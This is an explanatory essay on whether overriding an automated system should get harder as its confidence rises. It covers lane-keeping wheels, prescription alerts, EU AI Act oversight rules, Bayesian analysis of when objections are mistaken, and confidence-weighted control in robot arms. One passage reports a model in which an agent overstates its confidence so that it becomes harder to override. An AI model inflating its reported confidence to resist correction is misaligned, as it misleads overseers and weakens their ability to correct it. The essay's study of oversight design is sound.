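# Should overriding an AI be harder when the AI is more confident?

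## What it means to make an override harder

Many automated systems let a person overrule them but make it harder to do so. Some cars keep to their lane with a motor that turns the steering wheel, and a driver who wants to steer elsewhere has to push against it. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator with such a wheel. In every automated trial, the car followed a pre-recorded path that crossed a motorcyclist's, with no warning, and only the driver's steering could prevent a crash. In half of those trials, the motor kept pushing while the driver steered. In the other half, its force dropped to zero once the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, which is a light touch.

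Prescribing software can also make an override harder, by requiring paperwork rather than force. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a hospital in Shanghai where a program checks every outpatient prescription against a set of rules. If the program blocks a dose with a mid-level alert, the doctor must either change the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it.

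Neither the wheel nor the program gets harder to override when it is more likely to be right, but designers could build systems that do. A wheel could push harder when the car's software assigns its chosen path a 99% probability of being right than when it assigns 60%. A prescribing program could accept an override with a single click in a doubtful case and require a colleague's signature in a clear one. Whether that would be an improvement depends partly on what counts as an override, what makes one hard, and what it means for a machine to be confident.

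### Stops and substitutions

An override is a human act that stops, reverses or replaces what an automated system is doing or recommending. An override that only halts the system is a stop, as when a driver presses the button that cancels lane-keeping. One that puts the human's own action in place of the system's is a substitution, as when a driver leaves lane-keeping on but steers around a pothole.

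The EU's AI Act lists the power to override an AI's output separately from the power to stop the system. Its rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14* text of July 2026, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Another item requires that they can interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". A safe halt is harder to achieve for some machines than for others. Cancelling steering assistance at motorway speed leaves somebody to steer a moving car, whereas a program that drafts letters can simply stop. Stopping also has its own literature in the theory of corrigibility, the study of AI systems that accept correction and shutdown.

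Whether overriding decision software is a stop or a substitution depends on what the software was doing. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, distinguish programs that recommend an action, such as a screening test, from programs that challenge an action the clinician already intends, such as prescribing a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. Declining a recommendation can leave things as they were, which makes it close to a stop. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert that recommends action on high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it more than half the time, and one of their most common reasons was that they would measure the blood pressure again first. Overriding a challenge sends the doctor's own order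 through, so it is a substitution.

An override is mistaken if the system was right and warranted if the system was wrong. Telling them apart usually takes hindsight or an outside reviewer. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined alerts about dangerous drug combinations in primary care, and reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides (about 32%) inappropriate. Some of the other 338 overrides did not involve a wrong alert. Doctors' most common reason, given in 44% of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as the alert recommended, so they dismissed the warning but took its advice.

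### What an override can cost

Override friction is whatever an override requires of the person: force, time, steps, a written reason or another person's consent. At the extreme, it makes the override impossible. It is easiest to measure as a difference between two cases. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* (2026), a test protocol from the European car-safety programme, has testers swerve a car as if around a pothole, once with steering assistance on and once with it off, and compare the peak torque at the wheel. The same comparison works elsewhere. If a prescription normally takes two clicks and a flagged one takes two clicks and a written paragraph, the friction is the added paragraph.

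Delays and extra steps are the mildest ways to make an override harder in office software. In medical informatics, a "soft stop" is a prompt that requires one more click or a brief attestation before the clinician can go on, and a "hard stop" is a barrier. (Both terms refer to halting the clinician, the reverse of a stop as defined above.) Writing a reason takes more effort and leaves a record. Boxwala and colleagues value the record itself because, if many surgeons answer an opioid warning with "benefits outweigh risks", the hospital has grounds to move the threshold that triggers the warning.

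The Shanghai program combines several of these. At the lowest level, the software only notifies the doctor. At the middle level, the doctor's written reason goes to a pharmacist if one is online, and 30 seconds without a reply counts as approval. A pharmacist who refuses sends the prescription back, but the doctor can reject the refusal in writing and issue the prescription anyway, so the pharmacist makes an override harder but cannot prevent it. At the top level, the software will not issue the prescription until the doctor changes it. Tang and colleagues found that 1% of flagged prescriptions were not issued at the lowest level, 54% at the middle and 97% at the top. These percentages do not isolate the effect of friction, because the hospital's rules determined which prescriptions went to which level. They also do not show how many of the stopped prescriptions should have been stopped.

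A machine can resist an override with gradually more force until the override becomes impossible. In *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), a system for teaching people to drive a racing car, an adjustable level sets how much the steering motor contributes. At the lowest level, the driver steers alone. At level 100, the motor generates a torque meant to cancel the driver's exactly, and the driver's steering no longer affects the car's path.

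*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulates psychologists who review an AI's rating of how severe a patient's depression is. Each simulated psychologist has some probability of confirming the rating, raising it or lowering it, and the program draws one of these actions at random. Friction is a threshold, γ. If the program draws an override whose probability was below γ, it records a confirmation instead. Friction therefore removes the overrides that the simulated psychologist was least likely to make, which are not necessarily the mistaken ones. In the simulation, a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's ratings by 23%, but no real psychologist took part, so the figure reflects the program's rules.

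### Friction on accepting the machine's output

The measures so far make an AI's output harder to reject, but designers can also make it harder to accept. For example, *Article 14* bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric system's match of a face to a name until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

A gentler version has people think before they see the machine's answer, a technique researchers call a cognitive forcing function. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) lists these functions, along with waiting time, among several kinds of deliberate friction in AI tools, and notes that they can reduce reliance on bad advice while making the tools somewhat harder to use. The evidence for them is mixed. According to the survey of earlier experiments in *AI Watchdog* (2026), in one-off decisions, forcing people to commit to a judgement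 first curbs automatic acceptance more reliably than explanations do, but three such interventions failed in an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

A system can also make predictions harder to accept when the model is less confident. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse a design they call selective friction, in which the decision-maker always sees the model's prediction but a yellow flag appears beside it when the model is unsure. They compare it with selective abstention, in which the software withholds unsure predictions so that nobody can accept them. Both designs slow people down when the model is unsure, whereas making overrides harder as confidence rises would slow them down when it is sure. A designer can add either kind of friction, on acceptance or on overrides, without the other. The yellow flag,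 for example, leaves people as free to reject a confident prediction as a doubtful one.

### Four things called confidence

Confidence is the probability a system assigns, explicitly or implicitly, to being right. The term can mean confidence about at least four different things.

The most familiar is the probability of being right about the world. A credit model might put a probability $p$ of 0.9 on an applicant repaying a loan. Sargeant and colleagues convert such probabilities into a measure of uncertainty called Shannon entropy,

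$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when $p$ is one half. A $p$ of 0.9 and a $p$ of 0.1 both give about 0.47, because the model is as sure of default in one case as it is of repayment in the other.

That symmetry matters for risk scores, which people easily mistake for confidence. Gellad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, describe a trial in American primary care where a model estimates each patient's risk of an opioid overdose within three months. If the risk is above a threshold and the doctor orders a high dose, the software prompts the doctor for a written justification, though the doctor may dismiss or defer the prompt. Overdoses are rare, so a patient could be over the threshold with a predicted risk of 3%. The model would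 then be 97% confident that no overdose will happen, and the software would still add friction. The friction depends on the predicted risk, and the model may be very unsure whether the prescription is a mistake. Similarly, guidelines at the child-welfare hotline in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) strongly encourage staff to open an investigation when a call has one of the highest risk scores, so the pressure to follow the tool grows with the score.

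A system can also be more or less confident about what the user intends. A robot arm that helps someone reach for one of two cups may locate both accurately and still have to guess which one the person wants. The controller in the Delft simulator ran on fixed settings and made no real inference about the driver, as George and colleagues point out. Drivers felt understood when its path happened to suit them, but one complained that the car returned to its lane too early and nearly caused a crash.

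A probability computed from a camera image also assumes that the camera is working. A system that doesn't check this can assign a high probability to a conclusion based on an image taken through a dirty lens. Euro NCAP tests whether a car detects blocked sensors by covering its cameras and radars one at a time. The car scores no points for a test if the driver can still switch the assistance on after two minutes of driving with the sensor covered since start-up.

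The last sense is the confidence a language model states in words, as when a chatbot writes that it is 95% sure. The model generates that phrase like the rest of its answer, and the number may not match any probability inside the model or how often its answers are correct.

A car's confidence can be justified about some things and not others at the same time. Suppose a driver swerves within the lane to miss a pothole. The car's camera is clean, its estimate of the lane markings is accurate, and it is correct that drifting out of lane is dangerous. If its software classes the swerve as drifting, it will confidently resist the driver's steering even though it has misread what the driver is doing.

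### Calibration

A confidence figure is useful to the extent that it matches how often the system is right, which is called calibration. If a well-calibrated program flags ten prescriptions as wrong, each with 90% confidence, about nine of the flags should be correct. A doctor who overrode all ten would then be right to do so in about one case. If only six flags were correct, the program would be overconfident and four of the overrides would be warranted.

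Ten cases are too few to tell a calibrated program from an overconfident one, which takes a long record. A program whose true accuracy is 90% will get all ten right about 35% of the time, and eight or fewer right about 26% of the time. Good calibration also doesn't show which of the ten flags is wrong, because all ten have the same rating. Finding the wrong one takes information that the program lacks or has misjudged.

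A program can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident for some groups of patients. Suppose it flags 100 patients, each with 90% confidence, and 90 of the flags are correct, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If 80 of the patients belong to a well-documented group and 76 of their flags are correct, then only 14 of the other 20 flags are correct, or 70%. The program lacks what Sargeant and colleagues call within-group calibration. They note that developers rarely check for this, or even for calibration across the whole population.

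### Three possible answers

One option is to make overrides harder as the AI's confidence rises. Ten flags at 90% confidence would then be harder to overturn than ten at 60%. If nine of the ten flags at 90% are correct, the added difficulty would apply equally to the nine mistaken overrides and the one warranted override. Another option is to keep overrides easy at every level of confidence, so that a person can correct a wrong AI as easily when it is confident as when it is unsure. The drawback is that some people will overrule the AI when it is right.

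The remaining answer is that friction should depend on something other than confidence, such as how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, or whether the person is stopping the system or replacing its action with their own. European law already scales human oversight by similar criteria. *Article 14* requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of a system, a list that does not include the system's confidence.

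## The argument for scaling friction with confidence

The argument for making overrides harder as a machine's confidence rises needs five premises:

1. People sometimes override a machine that is right, and this does real harm.
2. The machine is right more often when its confidence is higher.
3. That is still true among the cases where a person objects.
4. Friction deters mistaken overrides at least as much as warranted ones.
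5. Blocking warranted overrides does no more harm than stopping mistaken ones prevents.

The third premise is easy to overlook. A machine may be right in 99% of the cases it rates at 99% confidence, but friction matters only when someone wants to override it. People object more often when something looks wrong to them, so the machine is usually less accurate in the cases they object to than in the rest.

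### How often the machine is right when someone objects

Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect. Suppose the machine is calibrated, so that at confidence $c$ it is right with probability $c$. Let $m$ be the chance that the person objects when the machine is right, and $h$ the chance that the person objects when it is wrong. The probability that the machine is right and the person objects is $cm$, and the probability that it is wrong and the person objects is $(1-c)h$. Given an objection, the chance that the machine is right is therefore

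$$q = \frac{cm}{cm + (1-c)h}.$$

If a person objects to 2% of the machine's right outputs ($m = 0.02$) and 60% of its wrong ones ($h = 0.6$), their objections in 10,000 cases at each level of confidence would be as follows.

| Confidence | Objections when the machine is right | Objections when it is wrong | Share of objections that are mistaken ($q$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 2,400 | 5% |
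| 90% | 180 | 600 | 23% |
| 99% | 198 | 60 | 77% |
| 99.9% | 200 | 6 | 97% |

At 90% confidence, the machine is usually right, but a person who objects to it is usually right too. Only at much higher confidence are most objections mistaken. The reason is easier to see in odds:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{m}{h}.$$

Here $m/h$ is 1/30, so an objection divides the odds that the machine is right by 30. At 99% confidence, those odds fall from 99:1 to 3.3:1.

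*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) gives a more general version of the formula, for tasks with more than two possible answers. The researchers used it to combine a person's label for an image with a classifier's probabilities. On one set of distorted photographs, the classifier alone was wrong 11.1% of the time and the people 9.99%, but the combination was wrong only 6.62% of the time. Giving the machine more weight when it is more confident can therefore beat always following either one. This supports the idea behind scaling friction with confidence, although software combined the answers and nobody faced any friction. The result also depended on calibration. As the researchers made a classifier more overconfident without changing its answers, the combination's error rate moved towards the classifier's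 own, because the person's label counted for less.

Both versions of the formula assume that $m$ and $h$ do not change with the machine's confidence. Kerrigan and colleagues doubt this holds exactly, though they found only weak violations in their two datasets. Violations could be larger where people can see the confidence score. Someone who would object on a hunch to an answer rated 90% might object to one rated 99% only after spotting a definite mistake. If that cut $m$ from 0.02 to 0.001 and left $h$ at 0.6, $q$ would be 14% at 99% confidence, compared with 23% at 90%. Friction that rose with confidence would then be greatest where objections were most reliable.

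People may also get worse at noticing a machine's errors as the machine improves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this old worry, known as the irony of automation, to AI agents, arguing that the more capable the system, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably. A high $q$ can therefore come from an inattentive person as well as from a good machine. If $h$ fell from 0.6 to 0.1, $q$ at 99% confidence would rise from 77% to 95%, which would seem to justify more friction even though the person now caught only 10 of every 100 errors instead of 60.

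Some systems avoid the question by not letting people object to confident outputs. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) sets an upper and a lower threshold on a classifier's score. The software accepts or rejects the clear cases automatically and sends the ambiguous ones to human reviewers. This is meant to balance accuracy against the cost of review, so the relevant figure is $c$, the machine's accuracy across all cases at a given confidence level. Once a person has objected, the relevant figure is $q$, the machine's accuracy on the cases people object to, which may be much lower.

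### When friction pays

Let $L$ be the loss from a mistaken override and $K$ the loss from blocking a warranted one. Suppose friction deters the same share $d$ of both. The expected gain from friction, per objection, is

$$d\,[\,qL - (1-q)K\,],$$

so friction pays only if $qL > (1-q)K$. In terms of confidence, the condition is

$$\frac{c}{1-c} > \frac{K}{L} \times \frac{h}{m}.$$

With $m = 0.02$ and $h = 0.6$ as before, and equal losses, friction reduces expected loss only above a confidence of about 0.968. If the loss from blocking a warranted override is ten times the loss from letting a mistaken one through, the threshold rises to about 0.997. The table shows why 99% confidence isn't enough in that case. Friction that deterred half of all overrides would stop 99 mistaken ones, avoiding a loss of $99L$, but it would also block 30 warranted ones, adding a loss of $300L$.

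This rule alone does not support friction that rises gradually. If friction deters both kinds of override equally, its strength affects only the size of the gain or loss, so a designer would do best to add no friction below the threshold and block all overrides above it. Gradual scaling makes sense if light friction mainly stops careless overrides while heavy friction stops everyone. Suppose a confirmation click deters half of mistaken overrides and a tenth of warranted ones, while a block stops all of both. If allowing a mistaken override and preventing a warranted one cause equal losses, the click is better than no friction above about 86% confidence, and the block is better than the click only above about 98%.

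These figures are illustrative and assume a binary choice, in which the person is right whenever the machine is wrong. In practice, a doctor may reject a bad recommendation and prescribe something worse. The rule also leaves out the time friction takes. In the simulation by Cenacchi and colleagues, a confirmation step added only a small delay to a psychologist's decision, but even a small delay could matter to a driver trying to avoid a crash.

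### Published models of when a machine should prevail

In the closest published analysis, *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) consider a driver who starts to change lanes while a faster car is approaching from behind. The driver's car could sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver can still change lanes by pushing harder, or ignore the driver's steering for a while. They call the stiff wheel soft protection and the ignored steering hard protection.

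The software has to detect that the driver is changing lanes and then judge whether it is safe, and it can fail at either step. If the lane change really is unsafe, the chance that hard protection prevents a crash is

$$P_{\text{hard}} = P(\text{detects the lane change}) \times P(\text{judges it unsafe} \mid \text{unsafe}).$$

Hard protection prevents a crash if the software detects the lane change and recognises that it is unsafe. Soft protection works only if the driver also gives up when the wheel stiffens, and a warning works only if the driver also heeds it. If the software detects 95% of lane changes and recognises 90% of the unsafe ones, hard protection prevents about 86% of crashes. If 70% of drivers give up when the wheel stiffens, soft protection prevents about 60%. Hard protection can never do worse than the other two on this measure, because it doesn't depend on the driver's response.

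If the lane change is safe, all three designs are equally likely to activate by mistake, but a false warning is annoying, a stiff wheel takes extra force to turn, and hard protection prevents the lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan expect such false alarms to be hard to reduce, partly because engineers prefer them to missed dangers.

Their model has no losses corresponding to $L$ and $K$, and it doesn't include how often drivers attempt unsafe lane changes. It can therefore show that hard protection prevents the most crashes, but not that it does more good than harm. The software classifies lane changes only as "safe" or "unsafe", with no degree of confidence that could set the resistance. The model includes the chance that a stiff wheel makes a driver give up an unsafe lane change, but not the chance that it makes a driver give up a safe one.

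The missing frequency can make a large difference. Suppose one attempted lane change in 100 is unsafe, and the software flags 90% of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. Only about 15% of the lane changes it resists would be unsafe. Hard protection could still be justified by the size of $L$, because a crash does far more harm than a missed lane change, even though the software would usually be wrong when it resisted.

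Inagaki and Sheridan also report driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and other colleagues in which the software was always right. Warnings failed to prevent accidents when drivers disregarded them, which supports the premise that people override machines that are right. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to let the software block a lane change, even though blocking prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

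Other models do include costs. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses each one's miss and false-alarm rates, the costs and benefits of each outcome, and how common failures are. The rule selects the better of the two for the task as a whole, whereas scaling friction would adjust the balance between them in each case.

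Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a model in which the balance does shift from moment to moment, but because of time pressure rather than the computer's confidence. An alarm signals an engine failure while an aircraft is accelerating for takeoff. The standard rule is to abort below a certain speed, called V1, and to continue from V1 on. The pilots have only a second or two to decide, the alarm may be false, and they may misread the situation or hesitate. Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alarm and proved that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. In between, the answer depends on the situation. Near V1, a slow decision becomes too dangerous, so authority shifts to the computer even if it is no more confident than it was earlier.

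### What fails if a premise is false

If people almost never override a machine that is right, $m$ is close to zero and so is $q$, except at extreme levels of confidence. Friction would then prevent almost no mistaken overrides. The argument also fails if mistaken overrides do little harm, because $L$ is then small. *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) defends asymmetric paternalism, meaning rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and place little burden on others. If mistaken overrides are rare or do little harm, friction burdens people with little benefit.

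If a machine's confidence doesn't match how often it is right, friction ends up in the wrong places. Suppose a machine that reports 99% confidence is right only 95% of the time. With the same $m$ and $h$, $q$ is about 39% instead of 77%, so friction that seemed beneficial at equal losses would do harm. The machine may also have an incentive to overstate its confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) models an agent that chooses both its action and the confidence it reports. If reporting higher confidence makes the agent harder to override, training that rewards it for finishing tasks could also reward exaggeration.

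Good calibration alone doesn't satisfy this premise. A machine that is right 66% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 66% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which overrides to make harder. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much people benefit when an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They had 110 people judge which colour of dot was most common in a short animation, then see an AI's answer and confidence before making a final choice. When the AI was right 66% of the time but no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, people's final accuracy was 67%. When its confidence separated them almost perfectly, people reached 78%. They also reached 78% with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but separated its answers equally well. The experiment didn't add friction to overriding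 the AI. If showing people an informative confidence score helps this much, friction has to be compared with showing the score alone, as well as with giving no help.

The premise about objections can fail even when the first two hold, because the person may know something the machine doesn't. Suppose a prescribing program is 99% confident that a drug is dangerous for a patient with a recorded allergy. One doctor overrides it out of habit. Another overrides it because the patient took the drug last month without a reaction, a fact missing from the record. The program has the same information in both cases, so it makes overriding equally hard for both doctors. If only doctors with such knowledge objected, every objection at 99% confidence could be warranted.

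*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on systems that decide whether a person or a model should make each prediction. Such a system can only average over what the person privately knows, so it does worse than an ideal system whenever that knowledge would change who should decide. The same limit applies to friction that depends only on the machine's data.

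The formula for combining answers can also fail in the opposite situation, when the person and the machine use the same information. Suppose a model has extracted everything useful from an X-ray, and a doctor with no other information objects to its answer. For that X-ray, the doctor is equally likely to object whether the model is right or wrong, so $m$ equals $h$ and $q$ stays at $c$. If $m$ and $h$ were instead averages from many X-rays, the formula could wrongly cut a confidence of 90% to 23%. Friction would be more justified in this case than the formula suggests.

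Friction may also deter people who are right to override more than people who are wrong. If it deters warranted overrides twice as readily as mistaken ones, the threshold at equal losses rises from about 96.8% to 98.4%. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models a person for whom taking over from a robot is worthwhile only if their inclination to do so is above a level that depends on the costs of switching control. In such a model, raising the person's cost of taking over stops the least inclined people first. That helps if people who are wrong tend to be less determined. But a panicking driver may wrongly push hard on the wheel, and a junior doctor with a justified doubt may give up at the first prompt. Whether real friction stops more of the right overrides or the wrong ones is an empirical question.

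Blocking a warranted override may do far more harm than allowing a mistaken one. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can Machines Prevent Human-Error Accidents?"), accepts that hard protection, which the driver cannot override, would work if someone could guarantee that the machine's judgement was never wrong. He then imagines a tanker full of petrol braking so suddenly just ahead that even full braking would not prevent a collision. Swerving into the next lane may be the driver's best chance, even with another car coming up from behind. By locking the steering, the car's software could do great harm even if it were 99.9% confident about the car behind, and correct.

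## Robots that take more control as they grow more certain

Some robot arms already become harder to overrule as their software becomes more confident. Many are assistive arms, which a person with limited movement steers with a joystick to pick up a cup or put away groceries. Steering every movement is slow because the arm can move and turn in more ways than the joystick can. In shared control, the software predicts what the person is reaching for and helps steer. The rule that weighs the person's command against the software's is called arbitration.

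The approach is common in research. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found 32 that blend the person's commands with the robot's and 22 that infer the person's goal. A newer system, described in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), gives little help while the person's goal is unclear and more as it becomes clearer.

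### Blending two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe many such systems with one formula. At each moment, the software reads the user's command, $U$. It predicts which object the user wants and works out the command that would move the arm there, $P$. The arm then carries out a weighted average of the two:

$$(1-a)\,U + a\,P.$$

The weight $a$ is the robot's share of control. When $a$ is 0, the user steers alone, and when it is 1, the software steers alone. In the designs discussed here, $a$ rises with the software's confidence in its prediction.

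Suppose a robot arm hovers between two cups, and pushing the joystick all the way commands a speed of 10 cm per second. The user wants the left-hand cup, but the software predicts that they want the right-hand one, so it commands 10 cm per second to the right.

| Robot's share ($a$) | Push to the left needed to hold the arm still | What a full push to the left does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% of a full push | Arm moves left at 6 cm per second |
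| 0.5 | A full push | Arm stays still |
| 0.8 | Four times a full push | Arm moves right at 6 cm per second |

To prevail, the user's command has to be more than $a/(1-a)$ times as large as the robot's. That ratio is 1/4 when the robot's share is 0.2 and 4 when it is 0.8. Because a joystick has a maximum, overriding becomes impossible once the robot's share passes one half, at least while the software commands full speed. The joystick feels no stiffer, so the user can notice the resistance only by watching the arm.

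Blending also keeps the arm moving after the user lets go, whereas an unassisted arm would stop. At a share of 0.8, the blended arm continues to the right at 8 cm per second, so the user needs a separate control to stop it.

### The timid and aggressive modes

The table holds $a$ fixed, but in a real system it changes as the user moves. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, give the fullest account of an experiment on how quickly it should rise. Eight students moved their own arms to control HERB, a two-armed robot, and tried to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, give the formula for the robot's confidence:

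$$c = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{D}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the user's arm position to the predicted target and $D$ is a fixed distance beyond which confidence is zero. In the timid mode, the robot's share rose with $c$ but levelled off before the robot had full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as $c$ passed a threshold.

Each student used both modes on four kinds of task. The target was either within easy reach or at the limit of the interface's reach. In half of the tasks, the experimenters told the robot the target, so its prediction was right. In the other half, the robot predicted whichever object was nearest to the user's position, which at first was the wrong one.

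| Task | Prediction | Faster mode | Preferred mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Right | About equal | Opinions split |
| Hard | Right | Aggressive | Aggressive |
| Easy | Wrong | Timid | Timid |
| Hard | Wrong | Timid | Timid |

Across all tasks, the aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower on average, but the robot was wrong half the time. Dragan and her co-authors estimate that the aggressive mode would be faster overall if the robot were wrong less than 16% of the time. At that rate, 84 right predictions save as much time as 16 wrong ones lose, so each wrong prediction loses about five times as much time as a right one saves. The exact ratio is uncertain because the study had so few participants, though its sample size was typical of the field. Among the studies with more than two participants in the review by Hagenow and colleagues, the median was 10.

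Speed did not fully explain people's preferences. On easy tasks where the prediction was right, some students chose the timid mode, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's motion in the aggressive mode without realising that they were no longer steering. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) later found a similar result in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*. Their method let people finish faster and with less input than a standard blending system, but users gave it mixed ratings because they also wanted to keep control.

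Students who had seen HERB make a wrong prediction stopped trusting the aggressive mode, and they couldn't tell from the robot's motion whether its prediction was right. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes the same problem in assistive arms. Users can't see which goal the software has inferred, so they notice a misunderstanding only when the arm has moved well off course, and correcting it then takes much more input. The paper proposes having the arm move in ways that make its inferred goal obvious early.

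### When resistance is evidence

HERB's confidence was about what the user wanted, and the user was the better judge of that. When a student moved away from the wrong object, $d$ increased, which lowered the robot's confidence and its share of control, so the override became easier as it went on.

Bayes' rule shows how quickly a user's pushes can lower the software's confidence. Suppose the software is 95% confident that the user wants the right-hand cup, and a firm push to the left is 20 times as likely from someone who wants the left-hand cup as from someone who wants the right-hand one. After one such push, the odds on the right-hand cup fall from 19:1 to about even. If a second push is equally informative, the software should be only about 5% confident in its original guess. If the arm still resists at full strength, its software is not using the best evidence available about what the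 user wants.

How much a push counts depends on the formula. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, calculate confidence in each possible target as

$$c = 0.3\,(\text{agreement}) + 0.7\,e^{-d},$$

where agreement is 1 if the user pushes straight towards the target and −1 if the user pushes straight away from it. Beside an object, where $d$ is close to 0, a full push away lowers confidence from 1.0 to 0.4. The researchers chose the weights in a pilot study, partly so that people could correct the robot. They also capped the robot's share at 0.8.

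They then tested what happens when the software's list of possible targets leaves out the object the user wants. Eighteen people tried to grasp an object that stood behind and between two decoys. In one version of the software, the list contained only the decoys. Pushing away from one decoy often meant pushing towards the other, so the software always had high confidence in a wrong target. One participant thought the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop". People did significantly worse with this help than with none. They rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 1.6 when steering alone, and nobody preferred the assisted version.

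A second version used the same rules for confidence and blending but found the objects with a camera on the arm. Frustration fell to 2.1, and most people preferred it. The friction had done harm because the software's list was incomplete. Even so, three of the 18 people preferred to steer alone in every task, including one in which the software had a complete list.

### Detecting that no known goal fits

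A camera can find a missing object, but it can't list everything a person might want to do with one. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) developed a method called Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy, which detects when the user's movements don't fit any goal in the software's set of known goals.

Ordinary probabilities over a list of goals have to add up to 1, so the software can be confident in one goal even when the user probably wants none of them. Suppose the list has only two goals. The user's path so far would be an 18 cm detour on the way to the first and a 30 cm detour on the way to the second, so the user probably wants neither. If each extra centimetre of detour makes a goal $e$ (about 2.7) times less likely, the first goal is still about 160,000 times as likely as the second, and the software would be more than 99.99%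 confident in it. In one of the researchers' own tests, the probability of a wrong goal quickly went to 1 in this way, and a rule based on it would have left the user with no control.

Their method instead gives each goal its own score, which does not depend on how badly the other goals fit. In slightly simplified form, the score is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{tk}{2(\lambda + \Delta)},$$

where $t$ is the number of time steps so far, $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the user controls the arm, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The detour, $\Delta$, is the cost of the user's path so far, plus the cost of the best route from there to the goal, minus the cost of the best route from the start. A direct path gives a small $\Delta$ and a high score.

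The software takes the most likely goal and sets the robot's share to

$$a = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{1}{\hat\beta}\right).$$

A score of 5 gives the robot a 0.8 share of control, and a score of 1 or less gives the user full control. If every goal scores below a threshold, the software classifies what the user is doing as new and can prompt them for demonstrations.

Returning full control keeps the robot from pulling towards a wrong goal and lets the software record how the person does the new task. If the robot resisted, the software would learn from distorted examples, because a user who is fighting wrong assistance moves differently, as Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) point out in *Assistive Teleoperation*.

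Zurek and colleagues tested the method with 11 people who used a keyboard to steer a simulated arm. When the software had learned the goal, the method did about as well as ordinary blending and better than no assistance. On two tasks the software had not learned, reaching a new goal and pouring from a cup, people using the method made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with ordinary blending. Their results were close to those with no assistance, as one would expect from software that had handed back control. After five demonstrations of each task, the software could help with both, and people needed less effort than when steering alone.

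The method can misidentify the user's goal in two situations. If the user is heading for an unknown object directly behind a known one, the path fits the known goal well until the arm reaches it. Zurek and colleagues also warn that someone with very erratic control might seem to be attempting a new task. The software would then withdraw its help from a person who may need it most.

### Certain about the goal, unable to reach it

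Software can identify the right cup and still knock it over. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, therefore measure two kinds of confidence. One AI model infers the task from camera images and gives a confidence in that inference, $c_{\text{intent}}$. A second model generates the arm's movements. To estimate its confidence in its own ability, $c_{\text{skill}}$, the software has it generate four extra versions of the next movement and checks how smooth they are and how closely they agree. The robot's share is

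$$a = \sigma\big(5\,(c_{\text{intent}} \times c_{\text{skill}} - 0.4) - \delta\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\delta$ runs from 0, if the user and the robot command the same direction, to 1, if they command opposite directions.

Suppose the software is 95% confident about the task, its skill confidence is only 0.2, and the user pushes directly against it. The formula gives the robot about 11% of the control. If the formula left out skill confidence, the robot would get about 85%, and the user could not override it even with a full push.

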